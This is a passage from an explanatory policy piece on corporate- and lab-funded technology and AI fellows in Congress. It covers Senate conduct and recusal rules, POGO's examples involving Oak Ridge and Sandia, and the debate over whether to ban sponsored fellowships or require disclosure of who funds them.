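Senate fellows have a firmer obligation, because those who work full-time for more than 90 days must agree to comply with the Senate's code of conduct. The Senate also tells them to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest involving their sponsor. But the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational or mainly a way of getting the office's work done, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021). A senator who decides that it is mainly educational gets a free expert.

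POGO's cases suggest that senators can be relaxed about possible conflicts of interest. The company that ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory had at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year from 2006. In 2015 Alexander led an effort to exempt the Energy Department's labs from a law on wasteful technology spending, while the company was paying a fellow in his office $168,000 a year. POGO called this the appearance of a conflict but did not show that the fellow had worked on the exemption.

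A sponsor would still benefit even if its fellows always recused themselves when they should. Sandia, another nuclear weapons lab, told POGO that its fellows never worked on issues affecting the labs. But one of them had written that the lab gained an employee who could "translate the political landscape into opportunities for the lab". He could do that after returning to Sandia without having broken any rule in Congress.

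Recusal is harder still for AI fellows, because their sponsors have an interest in almost any AI bill. A narrower recusal rule might work better. If Nvidia helps pay for a fellow, the fellow could stay out of chip export bills and still work on consumer education or fraud. The office would have to know who the donors were and what they wanted, so this rule would depend on disclosure.

### Would stricter rules leave offices with only lobbyists?

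About ten years before he spoke to Bordelon, Moore was a House aide who had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, which he said had made him "deeply uncomfortable". That experience led him to start TechCongress.

His story is the best argument against strict limits on fellowships. An office that loses its fellow still has to decide how to vote on the bill, and companies will offer to explain it. Moore thinks fellows who understand technology are "firmer checks on special interests" than staff who don't. Graves criticized the corporate logos but also saw fellowships such as AAAS's and TechCongress's as a useful stopgap while committees rebuild their expertise.

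An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office had one of the AAAS fellows, called outside fellowships an "essential pathway" for understaffed offices but said that money for permanent experts would reduce the need for fellowships. Fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them, so in that respect they are a poor substitute for permanent staff. Moore said two-thirds of TechCongress's fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but just under a third could.

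This argument is much stronger against banning fellowships, or corporate money for them, than against disclosure, because a ban could leave an office without its only AI expert, while disclosure adds some paperwork. The Senate has required disclosure since at least the 1990s, and its offices still attract fellows. In 2023, five AI companies helped pay for advisers who went to the Senate, which has a stricter reporting rule than the House. This is only a weak test of whether disclosure deters corporate sponsors, because the form covered who paid the fellows but not who paid AAAS.
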